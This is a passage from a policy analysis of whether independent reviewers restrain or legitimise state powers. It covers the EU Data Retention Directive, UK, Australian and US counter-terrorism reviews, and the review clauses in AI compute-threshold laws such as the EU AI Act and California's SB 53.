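| Completed reviews with clear conclusions or next steps | 79 of 88 |
| Reports that drew a reaction within six months | 17 of 77 from Parliament, 27 of 77 from the Council |

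The Commission was much better at writing reviews than at delivering them on time, and it rarely explained the delays. Legislators were partly to blame, because they often used vague terms such as "review" without saying what they expected. None of the four departments routinely reported whether it had taken the next steps it announced. Parliament and the Council may have used some reports later, but they responded slowly, which gave officials little reason to meet deadlines.

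The Commission could also overlook its own findings. In November 2013 it reported that laboratory tests of vehicle emissions might not represent real driving. An impact assessment for a proposal on vehicle pollution, published two months later, did not take this problem into account. The diesel emissions scandal broke in September 2015. Officials had missed an obvious opportunity to act, though paying attention to the earlier finding might not have prevented the scandal.

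The share of impact assessments that complied with "evaluate first" rose from 50% of those the Regulatory Scrutiny Board examined in 2016 to 75% in 2017. The auditors still thought the EU system compared well with those of most member states. The OECD's *Better Regulation Practices across the European Union 2022* (2022) likewise found that national governments made far too little use of evaluation. This is also a problem for the Commission, which depends on their evidence.

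More recent events suggest that the Commission drops these procedures when it is in a hurry. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including its first package to simplify sustainability rules for companies.

### A duty to keep everyone's phone records

The Data Retention Directive of March 2006 predates the five criteria and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, but it shows most clearly what can go wrong when governments supply the evidence about their own powers. Parliament and the Council adopted it after the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings. It required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for six months to two years, in case investigators of serious crime needed them. The records showed who had contacted whom,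 when and by what means, and where mobile phones had been, but not what anyone said.

The Directive required companies to store the data but left the most important limits on its use to national governments, which defined serious crime and decided which authorities could see the records. The EU had adopted it as an internal market rule, to stop different national duties from distorting competition between companies. Ireland challenged this legal basis, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 2009 because the Directive regulated companies, not police access to the data.

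Article 14 of *Directive 2006/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) gave the Commission until 15 September 2010 to evaluate how the law was working and how it affected companies and consumers. Five weeks after that deadline, Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner for home affairs, was still promising the evaluation. She wrote in *Answer given by Ms Malmström on behalf of the Commission* (2010) that it would determine whether the Directive needed amending, especially the list of data and the retention periods. Article 14 did not require the Commission to assess whether Europe needed the Directive at all, or whether it respected fundamental rights. To its credit, the Commission added a chapter on rights to the evaluation because of public criticism.

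### What the governments supplied

The Directive required governments to report each year how often authorities had obtained data, how old the data were and how often companies could not meet a request. Governments did not have to report what crime was under investigation or whether the data had helped. The European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011) records that 19 of the 27 member states supplied some statistics for 2008 or 2009, but only nine supplied the full set. When the Commission asked for evidence that the data had been necessary, ten governments cited particular cases.

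Authorities in the 19 countries made more than two million requests a year. The totals ranged from fewer than 100 in Cyprus to more than a million in Poland, where police had to send the same request to each of the main mobile companies. Bits of Freedom's *European Commission top 10 misleading statements on data retention* (2011) quotes Malmström as arguing that police would presumably not spend money and staff time on so many requests if the data were unhelpful. But authorities may make many requests simply because the records are easy to obtain.

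The individual cases were better evidence. In Germany, someone murdered a police officer, escaped in the victim's car, abandoned it and phoned for another ride. There were no witnesses or forensic evidence, so investigators relied on phone records. Finland reported that the data had been important or essential in 56% of 3,405 requests. The Netherlands counted 24 court judgments in seven months of 2010 in which the data had been decisive. Dutch authorities had made about 85,000 requests in 2008, so decisive cases were probably a very small share of the total. However, the data can also help investigations that never reach court.

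A case solved with phone records does not necessarily show that the Directive worked, because companies already kept some records for billing. Suppose police solve 100 cases with phone records, and companies would have kept the records in 90 of them anyway. The Directive made the difference in only the other ten. Sweden's contribution, for example, described serious crimes in which old phone records had been crucial, but Sweden had not yet put the Directive into national law, so companies had kept those records without being required to.

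The European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that advises EU institutions on privacy, made a similar objection in an opinion on the report. The statistics did not measure results or show whether the data existed because of the Directive or for business reasons. The supervisor suggested looking at countries without retention laws, especially Germany, Romania and the Czech Republic, where constitutional courts had annulled the laws implementing the Directive. If police there had solved no fewer serious crimes afterwards, the case for the Directive would have been much weaker, but the Commission had not made this comparison.

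The Commission also seems to have demanded stronger evidence from critics than from governments. A German survey for a civil society group found that people intended to avoid phones or the internet in some situations because of data retention. The Commission replied that nothing corroborated that people had actually changed their behaviour. This was a reasonable objection, but governments' statements that the data were "indispensable" often had no better support.

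### How the uses spread

The evaluation revealed more about how far the power had spread. Most governments that had implemented the Directive allowed retained data to be used for purposes beyond those it covered. They could do this because an older EU privacy law, still in force, let them authorise retention for wider purposes.

- Eight countries, including France, Italy and Poland, required retention for purposes such as crime in general, crime prevention or state security.
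- France also used the data to protect intellectual property.
- Fourteen countries gave access to intelligence services or the military, and six to tax or customs authorities.
- Only eleven required judicial authorisation for every request.

National data protection authorities found that some companies were also keeping information outside the Directive's scope, such as the addresses of websites that people had visited. The European Parliament had called for the Directive to cover search engines to help find people who sexually abuse children.

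The scope creep had several sources. National legislatures had widened the purposes of data retention, companies had kept extra data, and members of the European Parliament wanted a further expansion for a sympathetic reason. The Commission reported all of this openly, but it treated the differences between countries mainly as a failure to harmonise the rules. It did acknowledge that these differences might also make the use of the data too unpredictable for citizens.

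The Commission concluded that data retention was a "valuable tool" and that the EU should continue to support and regulate it. It promised to consider shorter retention periods, fewer types of data, tighter limits on access and independent supervision. It was much less open to replacing retention with "data preservation", under which companies keep the records of particular suspects after a court order. Most governments objected that an order made after a crime could not recover records that companies had already deleted. That is a real drawback, but the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted the two systems properly compared by their results, not just by how much data each made available.

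In the same month, the Commission decided to ask the Court of Justice to fine Sweden for failing to implement the Directive. The German think tank cep objected that the Commission was enforcing a law it considered inadequate and had drawn no conclusions from its own chapter on rights. The Commission never proposed the revision it had promised.

### What the Court asked

The Court of Justice annulled the Directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. Ojanen explains in *Privacy is more than just a seven-letter word* that the Irish High Court and Austria's Constitutional Court had asked the Court to rule on the Directive's validity. The Irish High Court had agreed to seek a ruling 11 months before the Commission published its evaluation, so the evaluation did not prompt the Irish case.

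The Court of Justice accepted that retained data could help solve serious crimes, but found that the Directive interfered with private life and data protection more than was strictly necessary (*The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, 2014).

| Subject | The Commission in 2011 | The Court in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Valuable, and sometimes indispensable, according to governments | Useful, but usefulness does not make such a wide duty necessary |
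| People affected | Mainly considered costs to companies and effects on consumers | Practically the whole European population, including people with no link to serious crime |
| Access to the data | National rules differ, so consider harmonising them | No adequate limits on access, and no requirement for prior approval by a court or independent body |
| Retention period | Consider shorter periods, or different periods for different data | No objective criteria to keep the period to what is strictly necessary |
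| Security | National rules are inconsistent, so consider stronger standards | Too few safeguards against abuse, and no duty to keep the data in the EU |
| Result | Keep the Directive and amend it | Invalid from the start |

The Commission had already published evidence on most of these faults. For example, its figures showed that 86% of the data that authorities requested in nine countries in 2008 was less than six months old, which made a two-year limit hard to defend. The Court asked whether the Directive itself confined a serious intrusion to what was necessary, and it did not need better statistics to decide that. Article 14, by contrast, had directed the Commission towards possible amendments.

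The courts and the people who brought the cases therefore deserve the credit for this restraint. National retention laws did not automatically lapse with the Directive, and Britain passed an emergency law three months later to preserve its own system.

### Relying on the users of a power

The Commission could hardly have evaluated the Directive without asking the police, who knew when a phone record had led them to a suspect. But police remember searches that solved a case much better than ones that led nowhere, and they are unlikely to know about someone who stopped phoning a lawyer or a helpline because the call would leave a record. National governments also had an interest in the evaluation's outcome, since most had voted for the Directive and their own agencies used the data.

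Critics of the Directive also had an interest in how it was judged. Shortly before the Commission's report appeared, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published a rival evaluation, *Shadow evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (2006/24/EC)* (2011), which concluded that Europeans had gained nothing from the Directive. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with cases such as the German murder, unless companies would have kept the records anyway. An evaluator who asks campaigners as well as police gets a wider range of evidence, but still needs a way to check both sides' claims.

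Fine's auditors at the FBI and Anderson's team in Britain could do this because they read the agencies' internal files. The Commission relied mainly on questionnaires, meetings and whatever statistics governments chose to send. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must both review the law and enforce the rules on the largest models, so it would hold much of the evidence itself but would also be judging its own work.

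Better record-keeping from the start would have helped the 2011 evaluation most. If police had noted, for each request, the suspected crime, the result and whether the company would have kept the data anyway, the Commission could have estimated what the Directive added. When the Commission asked governments to show that the data had been necessary, the Directive had already been in force for four years and most governments had no such records to send.

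## Whether reviewers restrain powers or legitimize them

The main cases so far differ in how the power spread, what the reviewer could see and what happened next.

| Case | How the power spread, or might have | Reviewer's access | What changed | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and search without suspicion (UK) | More frequent use | Secret material, through cooperation | Parliament replaced the power with a narrower one | Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights |
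| Port examinations (UK) | More data taken from each traveller | Secret material, through cooperation | Shorter examinations and more rights for travellers | Ministers' fear of losing in court |
| Relocation of terrorism suspects (UK) | Open amendment | Secret material, including closed judgments | Relocation returned, with a higher standard of proof | The coalition parties needed a compromise |
| Surveillance law, 2015–16 (UK) | Secret interpretation and open amendment | Secret material, with a small team | Judges approve warrants, but agencies gained a new power | Court cases, another panel and an expiry date |
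| Counter-Extremism Bill (UK) | Copying from terrorism law | A draft that officials showed him | Ministers never published the bill | Objections from others who saw the draft |
| Control orders and detention (Australia) | Open amendment | Legal power to compel evidence | Parliament renewed every power, then repealed one in 2020 | The agency had never used the power it lost |
| Disclosing secret operations (Australia) | A new offence that covered journalists | Legal power to compel evidence | Narrower offence for outsiders | Media campaign |
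| Bulk phone records (US) | Wider reading of the law | Classified files | Congress ended bulk collection | Snowden's leak, a court ruling and an expiry date |
| FBI searches about Americans (US) | More frequent use | Classified files | Searches fell steeply | The FBI's own changes and the 2024 law |
| Exigent letters (US) | Agents bypassed the legal procedure | FBI files and staff | The FBI banned the letters | None as strong as the audit |
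| Review of the Investigatory Powers Act (UK) | Open amendment | The Home Office reviewed its own law | Wider powers, with some new safeguards | Agencies would probably have asked anyway |
| Data Retention Directive (EU) | Wider national uses | Whatever governments supplied | The Court of Justice annulled the Directive | Litigation that began before the evaluation appeared |

Most of these powers ended up narrower or better controlled in some respect. But the reviewer is the leading explanation in only three cases: the port examinations, the Australian disclosure offence and the exigent letters. In all three, the government kept the underlying power.

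### The argument for legitimation

The argument that review mainly legitimises powers rests on four claims:

1. Governments choose the reviewer and the questions.
2. Reviewers who challenge a power's existence lose influence.
3. Reviewers therefore propose adjustments.
4. Their approval makes the power easier to renew or expand.

British ministers said openly that they wanted independent review to reassure the public. Anderson (2014) recounts in *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* that the Home Secretary told MPs in 1977 that he hoped to reassure people concerned about civil liberties. In 1984 a Home Office minister said the new annual reviewer would be "a person whose reputation would lend authority to his conclusions", because the government would not publish some of the evidence.

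The claim about government control fits Britain well. Three Home Office officials told Anderson's clerks that they wanted legal advice, then came to his office and offered him the job. He was representing a man accused of past links to Osama bin Laden at the time, so he was not an obvious ally for ministers. Since 2013 a panel has had to draw up a list of suitable candidates, but ministers make the final choice and decide alone whether to reappoint.

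A government's control over what a reviewer examines probably matters more than its control over who holds the post. The UK government refused to extend the reviewer's remit to all national security law, and Anderson noted that reviewers had examined immigration powers only when the Home Secretary asked. This is less true of the American inspectors general and the Australian Monitor, who could start their own reviews.

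Ministers tend to reject challenges to a power's existence. By the time Blackbourn (2016) wrote *The Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's First Term*, the Australian government had eventually answered 20 of Bret Walker's 82 recommendations. It had adopted some that expanded counter-terrorism law, but he had less success with those that would have cut it back or added safeguards. In *Let independent security monitor finish his work*, Blackbourn and McGarrity thought it ironic that Walker's thoroughness had apparently exposed his office to abolition. The Prime Minister argued for closing it because Walker had already reviewed all the relevant laws and the previous government had ignored his recommendations.

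However, reviewers do not always lose their post when ministers reject a proposal. In 1987 Lord Colville recommended that Britain not renew its power to exclude terrorism suspects from parts of the country. Ministers kept the power, but Colville remained the reviewer until 1992. A new Home Secretary later said he was inclined to let the power lapse, even though Colville's successor still considered it useful.

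It is harder to show that reviewers propose adjustments because they fear losing influence, since they may simply think the power is justified. Anderson made 73 recommendations in his first three years, and the Treasury promptly adopted all 12 that concerned its procedures for freezing terrorist assets. But he also made some that he fully expected ministers to reject, such as letting people arrested under the Terrorism Act apply for bail. Australia's current Monitor, Jake Blight, is also looking beyond small changes. According to LSJ Online's *Strong laws and a free press*, he told Parliament in July 2026 that the espionage and foreign interference regime, which had added 28 offences in 2018, was "over-built".

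Familiarity with officials may influence reviewers more than a wish to please ministers does. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a stricter test of suspicion for using the more intrusive port powers than Anderson did. Anderson thought the time he had spent watching officers at ports might explain the difference. His explanation suggests that access can make a reviewer more sympathetic to the people he observes.

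There is good evidence that a reviewer's approval can protect a power. In 2011 a High Court judge refused to let a claimant challenge the port power, citing Lord Carlile's annual reports as confirmation that the power was effective and necessary. Anderson concluded that review can act as "a veil" that shields powers from other scrutiny. But approval does not guarantee that a power will be adopted or kept. Carlile gave qualified support to Tony Blair's proposal to let police question terrorism suspects for up to 90 days before charge, and Parliament defeated it. Section 702 also expired in 2026 despite approval from the American privacy board's staff.

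The argument that reviewers legitimize powers is therefore strongest where ministers choose both the reviewer and the subject of the review, and where politicians from several parties trust the result. But the public may still have been right to trust the reviewer. If a power is necessary and an honest investigator says so, it may be good that the review makes the power easier to keep.

### The argument for restraint

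Defenders of review argue that reviewers with access to secret information can correct official claims. They also argue that published reviews give courts, legislators and journalists evidence they could not obtain themselves, and that officials act more carefully when they expect scrutiny.

The American reviews of bulk phone records and National Security Letters are the clearest evidence that reviewers with access to the evidence can correct official claims. The published reports included enough detail for outsiders to understand why the reviewers disagreed with officials. In Britain, the public more often has to trust the reviewer's description of evidence it cannot see.

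A dispute over secret evidence in civil cases shows how a British reviewer can get around this problem. In 2011 the government proposed "closed material procedures", in which a judge considers evidence withheld from the person suing the government and that person's lawyers. It told Parliament that courts could not fairly resolve some cases without them. Anderson said publicly that his initial briefings did not give him enough information to reach a firm view. The government responded by giving him unrestricted access to seven cases. He then concluded that courts should have the option in a small number of claims, which helped the government's case.

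Courts and legislators do use reviewers' reports. Anderson counted more than 30 court cases from 2003 to early 2014 that cited statistics, evidence or opinions from reviewers. During the debates on closed material procedures, 14 MPs and 17 members of the House of Lords referred to his evidence 87 times. These counts measure attention more than influence, and they include politicians who quote a reviewer to support a decision they have already made. Anderson observed that politicians tend to use the reports selectively in the most heated debates.

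Publication may also have little effect until something else attracts attention. Anderson's reports were the first to publicise the police's claim that they could copy travellers' phones without suspicion, but the media and Parliament still showed only limited interest in the port power. In August 2013, police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, who they thought might be carrying documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day. Because he had already published his concerns, legislators could use his findings as soon as they became interested.

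The claim that officials behave better when they expect scrutiny has the least support. Anderson described private conversations with ministers about clauses the ministers were considering, but outsiders cannot check what they would otherwise have done. Hall's account of border officers who knew of his criticism is also indirect evidence, and it is unclear why the FBI kept its stricter approval rule after reading a draft audit. In Britain, searches without suspicion rose despite Carlile's repeated appeals, which counts against the claim.

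Some of reviewers' influence is necessarily private, so the lack of documents does not prove their accounts wrong. But reviewers have an interest in believing that their work matters. Anderson acknowledged this difficulty in his later essay, which he offered as an insider's account, leaving an impartial assessment to others.

### What reviewers told researchers

In their 2019 study, Jessie Blackbourn, Fiona de Londras and Lydia Morgan tried to look beyond any one reviewer's recollections. They spent 18 months collecting and investigating evidence, according to a summary of their research. They conducted 24 interviews and analysed laws, policy documents and parliamentary records. The interviewees included former senior members of government, according to the University of Birmingham.

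Blackbourn, de Londras and Morgan's *Appendix* (2019) includes questions about what happened after interviewees made recommendations and what determined whether a review led to change. Such interviews are a good way to learn how reviewers work, but a less reliable way to measure their effect. A reviewer may remember that a minister accepted a proposal without knowing whether officials had already decided to adopt it. The documents provide a partial check, but 24 interviews cannot show how often reviews change policy.

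Blackbourn and colleagues warned that reviews are open to "cynical deployment" because the executive controls them. Governments also favour some reviewers over others, and those with access to secrets gain a reputation for understanding the threat better. Favoured reviewers can use this position to pass on the experiences of people ministers would otherwise ignore, but whether they do depends largely on the individual reviewer.

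Many counter-terrorism laws and practices received little or no review. Reviewers usually concentrated on whether officials acted lawfully and whether a measure worked, and paid much less attention to unforeseen consequences or effects on society. A power could therefore pass a review even if it made innocent people afraid to attend meetings or speak to the police.

A reviewer's influence also depended on timing. A reviewer might have to wait for a change of government or a burst of media attention before anyone would reconsider a power, and by then the power might be entrenched.

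The University of Birmingham's *Notes from the Field*, an adapted extract from the book, describes a dilemma over "pitch" that reviewers faced because governments tended to ignore radical recommendations. Forthright criticism may sound hostile to ministers, while a cautious report may leave out the most serious problem. This account supports the claim that reviewers consider what governments will accept, but it does not show how often they change their conclusions as a result.

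The University of Birmingham's *Research Findings* calls counter-terrorism review "quite effective" at holding the state to account, but says government control, secrecy, mistrust and weak parliamentary scrutiny limit it. Debates on reviews often attracted few MPs, and Parliament rarely objected when it received statistics without any evaluation.

### Other assessments

Academic assessments of the British office have been fairly favourable. Blackbourn and Walker, in *Independent assessment of the current balance between terrorism laws and civil liberties*, argue that an independent expert adds something to the work of courts and Parliament. They also say the office could increase the legitimacy of counter-terrorism, which they treat as a consequence of good governance. This is a useful reply to critics who regard any increase in legitimacy as a failure. But Walker had worked closely with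 the office as Anderson's special adviser.

Blackbourn (2021), in *Mechanisms for Reviewing and Monitoring National Security Laws*, considers both the British and Australian mechanisms strong and notes that both offices escaped abolition. Their survival shows that governments came to accept them, but not whether they restrained anyone, since a government might keep a reviewer who is either effective or merely convenient.

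The Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law's *Report of the Independent Commission on UK Counter-Terrorism Law, Policy and Practice* (2025), which ministers did not commission, reached harsher conclusions about British terrorism law. It followed a three-year inquiry that took evidence from more than 200 people and organisations. A former Lord Chief Justice of Northern Ireland led the inquiry, and its members included a former Attorney General and a former chief constable. Charitable foundations paid for it, including the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, which had also funded the 2019 study.

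The inquiry found that Parliament rarely repeals counter-terrorism measures, and the commissioners treated the 2012 repeal of stop and search without suspicion as a rare exception. The inquiry also found that some measures spread to ordinary law. For example, the government limited the right to silence for terrorism suspects in Northern Ireland, and similar limits now apply to all criminal suspects. Decades of independent review had therefore not stopped the general expansion of these laws, though they may have slowed it.

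The 113 recommendations include several that would reduce ministers' control over the Independent Reviewer:

- The reviewer would cover every power used for counter-terrorism, including immigration and citizenship powers.
- The reviewer would serve four years, with no more than one renewal, and have a security-cleared assistant.
- The government would have to publish each report within 12 months of the year it covers.
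- Emergency laws would expire after three years, and new counter-terrorism laws would face a review within four.

The commissioners also recommended replacing "influence" in the definition of terrorism with "coerce, compel or subvert". Anderson had unsuccessfully proposed a similar change in 2014. They wanted bans on organisations to expire after five years unless ministers renewed them. The commissioners could propose more fundamental changes because they were free from government control, but they had no stronger means of getting ministers to act.

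### When restraint appears

As the contrast between Walker and Anderson suggests, a reviewer's access to secrets does not by itself explain the differences between the cases. Several other conditions appear more often where a reviewer made a difference:

- The reviewer asks for a fairer or narrower power, or shows that officials are breaking existing rules.
- The report contains cases or counts that officials cannot easily dispute.
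- A likely court defeat, an expiry date or a close vote makes it costly for the government to do nothing.
- The public feels safer, or a new government wants to reverse its predecessor's policy.

The exigent letters met the first two conditions particularly well. The FBI could abandon the letters without losing a power that Congress had given it, and the inspector general had documents showing that the practice was improper. Ending the bulk collection of phone records required more outside pressure because intelligence agencies had to give up an entire programme. Reviewers had much less success in changing the British definition of terrorism, where no court ruling or deadline required ministers to respond.

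Political opportunity was especially important in Britain after the 2010 election. Anderson listed five changes that restored some civil liberties between 2010 and 2012, including a shorter limit on detention before charge and milder restrictions on terrorism suspects. He attributed two of them to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, but thought the main impetus was the governing parties' election manifestos. His account is persuasive because he was a serving reviewer and gave most of the credit to others. Reviewers still influenced the details. When ministers replaced control orders with TPIMs in 2011, they adopted Carlile's recommendation to limit restrictions on a suspect to two years.

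Powers may go unrestrained even when most of these conditions are present, as when an American warrant requirement failed on a tied House vote in 2024. The conditions make restraint more likely, but they come from about a dozen well-known cases, and a different set of cases might yield other conditions.

### One review can do both

Anderson's work on closed material procedures both legitimised and restrained the power. His conclusion that some cases needed secret evidence helped the government win support for the procedure. But he argued that judges, rather than one party to the case, should decide whether to use it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed, and the opposition backed amendments, which became law after the government lost several votes. A minister later said Anderson had helped persuade the government to change its position on several issues.

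Whether such a review restrains the government overall depends on what Parliament would have done without it. Suppose ministers want a power that police would use 1,000 times a year, and Parliament has an even chance of rejecting it, so the expected number of uses is 500. A reviewer then approves the power on condition that a judge authorises each use, which makes Parliament certain to pass it. The review increases the expected number of uses if judges allow more than 500 a year and reduces it if they allow fewer, though in either case each use is probably better justified.

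The balance can also change after a review ends, as it did with the restrictions on terrorism suspects. Carlile's two-year limit took effect in 2011, and Parliament adopted Anderson's higher standard of proof in 2015, when it brought relocation back. An assessment in 2016 would have counted both as clear successes for reviewers. But according to the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law, a 2021 Act lowered the standard of proof and let restrictions last five years.

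### Which powers receive a reviewer

All these comparisons have a selection problem, because governments and legislatures usually appoint reviewers where a power is already controversial. Campaigners, journalists and lawyers are also likely to challenge such a power, so it might have become narrower without a reviewer, and ignoring this would exaggerate the reviewer's influence. Some compute rules may attract little public notice, and a reviewer of those rules would have fewer allies.

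Selection can also make reviewers look weaker than they are. Governments often fight hardest for powers they consider essential, which may also be the ones legislators most want reviewed. A reviewer who achieves little against such resistance might have more success with a less important power. Conversely, ministers may commission a review when they are already willing to compromise, which makes the reviewer look more persuasive.

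A fair test would compare similar powers with and without a reviewer. The closest British comparison is between restrictions on terrorism suspects, which reviewers have examined regularly, and the removal of citizenship, which has mostly been outside their remit. The reviewer must report on removals that leave someone stateless, but need not report on those affecting people who hold or could claim another nationality. Ministers have removed citizenship from more than 220 people since 2002 on the ground that it served the public good, while the legal thresholds fell and safeguards weakened.

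The restrictions on suspects became milder in 2011, which is consistent with reviewers having some effect, but harsher again in 2015 and 2021. The two powers also differ too much for a firm conclusion. Police and MI5 must keep monitoring a suspect who is under restrictions in Britain, whereas removing the citizenship of someone abroad can keep that person out of the country. Ministers may therefore have used the citizenship power more because it took fewer resources, whether or not anyone was reviewing it.

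## Compute rules in force and the reviews they already require

Compute rules are much newer than police search powers or the surveillance of phone records, so it is too early to test whether a reviewer has restrained one. As of December 2026, four laws matter most. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day Illinois's SB 315 starts requiring large developers to file disclosure statements. Each law requires some kind of review, but none appoints an outsider to examine how officials use it.

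| Law | Trigger | Who has duties | Who can change the trigger | Who reviews the law, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption; the Commission can also designate models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission, by August 2029 and every four years |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the trigger, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | The Legislature | Department of Technology, by January 2027 and every year (definitions only) |
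| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The Legislature | An office in the Department of Financial Services, every year from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same two groups | The General Assembly | The state's emergency management agency, by January 2029 and every year |

### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, if those models pose "systemic risk". These providers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines by comparison with the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51 presumes that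 any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. A provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using other criteria such as how many people use it.

The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, found four models above that threshold in the data for 2023 and cited an estimate of about 30 by April 2025. Some of those 30 were probably well behind the best models by then, but the presumption still applied to them.

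Article 51 lets the Commission correct this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Commission should use this power when necessary to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but the article sets no date for checking whether a change is needed. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. The Commission must report on how the delegation has worked about nine months before the five years end, so legislators should have a report by late 2028, though it will be the Commission's account of its own decisions.

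### What Article 112 covers

The Commission also writes every report under the Act's main review clause. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how it is implemented. Before those amendments, the European Commission's *Article 112* set these main tasks:

- Every year, assess whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices.
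- By August 2028, and every four years afterwards, assess whether to extend the areas that count as high-risk, change the transparency list or strengthen supervision.
- By August 2028, assess whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources.
- By August 2029, and every four years afterwards, evaluate the whole Act, including the structure of enforcement.
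- By August 2031, assess how enforcement has worked in the first years.

The compute threshold is not on this list. The European Commission could discuss it in the 2029 general evaluation but is not required to. Article 112 also requires the AI Office to develop an objective method for assessing risk, but only to guide changes to the lists of high-risk uses, prohibited practices and systems that need transparency measures. In its report on one of the yearly reviews, the Commission applied this requirement to the high-risk and prohibited lists.

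Several of the tasks point towards expanding the law. The 2028 report must consider "extending existing area headings or adding new area headings" for high-risk uses, but there is no matching instruction to consider removing any. Evaluators must establish whether the AI Office's powers are sufficient, but they aren't required to check whether it has demanded documents it didn't need. Officials may still recommend a narrower law, because any proposal to amend the Act must take account of technology and fundamental rights. But an evaluator who follows the instructions closely will spend more time looking for gaps in the law than for excessive regulation.

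The 2028 report must also pay attention to fines, technical standards, the resources of national authorities, and how many companies enter the market and how many of them are small. The company figures could show whether the Act is discouraging newcomers. A count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and an account of what the AI Office did with the information it received about them would be more useful for detecting scope creep. Article 112 doesn't require either, even though providers of the largest models report to the Commission directly.

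### Three American states

The state laws divide companies into two tiers. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish basic facts about each new model it releases and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These definitions come from California's law, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word.

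The revenue test keeps the heavier duties away from small companies even if a training run of 10²⁶ operations becomes cheap. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version of New York's bill covered a model only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. The final version adopted California's definitions instead, so more developers will enter the lower tier as computing gets cheaper, though the duties there are fairly light.

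All three laws also count the compute used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and uses a thousandth as much compute to adapt it. The adapted model is above the threshold. The California and New York laws apply only if the developer itself has used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold, so they should not cover the start-up. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) states this condition less clearly. A regulator could arguably read it to cover the start-up, which would widen the law without changing the threshold.

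Each legislature wrote the compute threshold into its statute, so changing it would normally take another vote. Rules and guidance could still affect which borderline models are covered. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new AI office can make rules, and officials will have to decide what counts as a "material modification" of a model.

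In New York and Illinois, the office that administers the law also reviews it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a yearly report that summarises incidents and recommends any updates to the law. Illinois requires almost the same. Neither law specifies what the agency must consider before recommending an update, so it could propose a wider law, a narrower one or no change without explaining why. Both states also charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the law. Those companies might welcome a lower revenue threshold, because more companies would then share the cost.

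### California's yearly review of its definitions

California assigned the review of its legal definitions to the Department of Technology, which does not receive the incident reports. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to tell the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definitions should continue to cover models at the frontier, developers who are themselves at the frontier, and frontier developers with ample resources.

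This is the best threshold review in the four laws, because it gives the department a standard for narrowing the definition as well as widening it. If the 10²⁶ operations threshold eventually covers models far behind the best, the definition no longer fits its stated purpose, and the department should recommend a higher number or a different test. The department must also consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

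The department does not have to count the companies the law covers, estimate their costs or find out what officials did with the companies' reports. The review clause gives it no power to demand records, and the Legislature has no duty to respond. The department must follow federal definitions as far as they fit California's purposes. If Congress adopted a lower threshold for some other reason, the review could bring that threshold into state law.

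The legislators who passed SB 53 wrote in its findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. Extending the law for that reason would be justified if the evidence supported it, and because an extension would need a new vote, someone would have to make the case for it in public.

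*SB 1047*, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed faster updates. A state agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The board might have developed more expertise than legislators have, but its decisions would have attracted much less attention than a bill does. The agency would also have had to revisit the law's scope even in years when nothing had changed.

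### Federal rules that did not last

President Biden created the first national reporting duty by executive order in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The Secretary of Commerce could change both thresholds.

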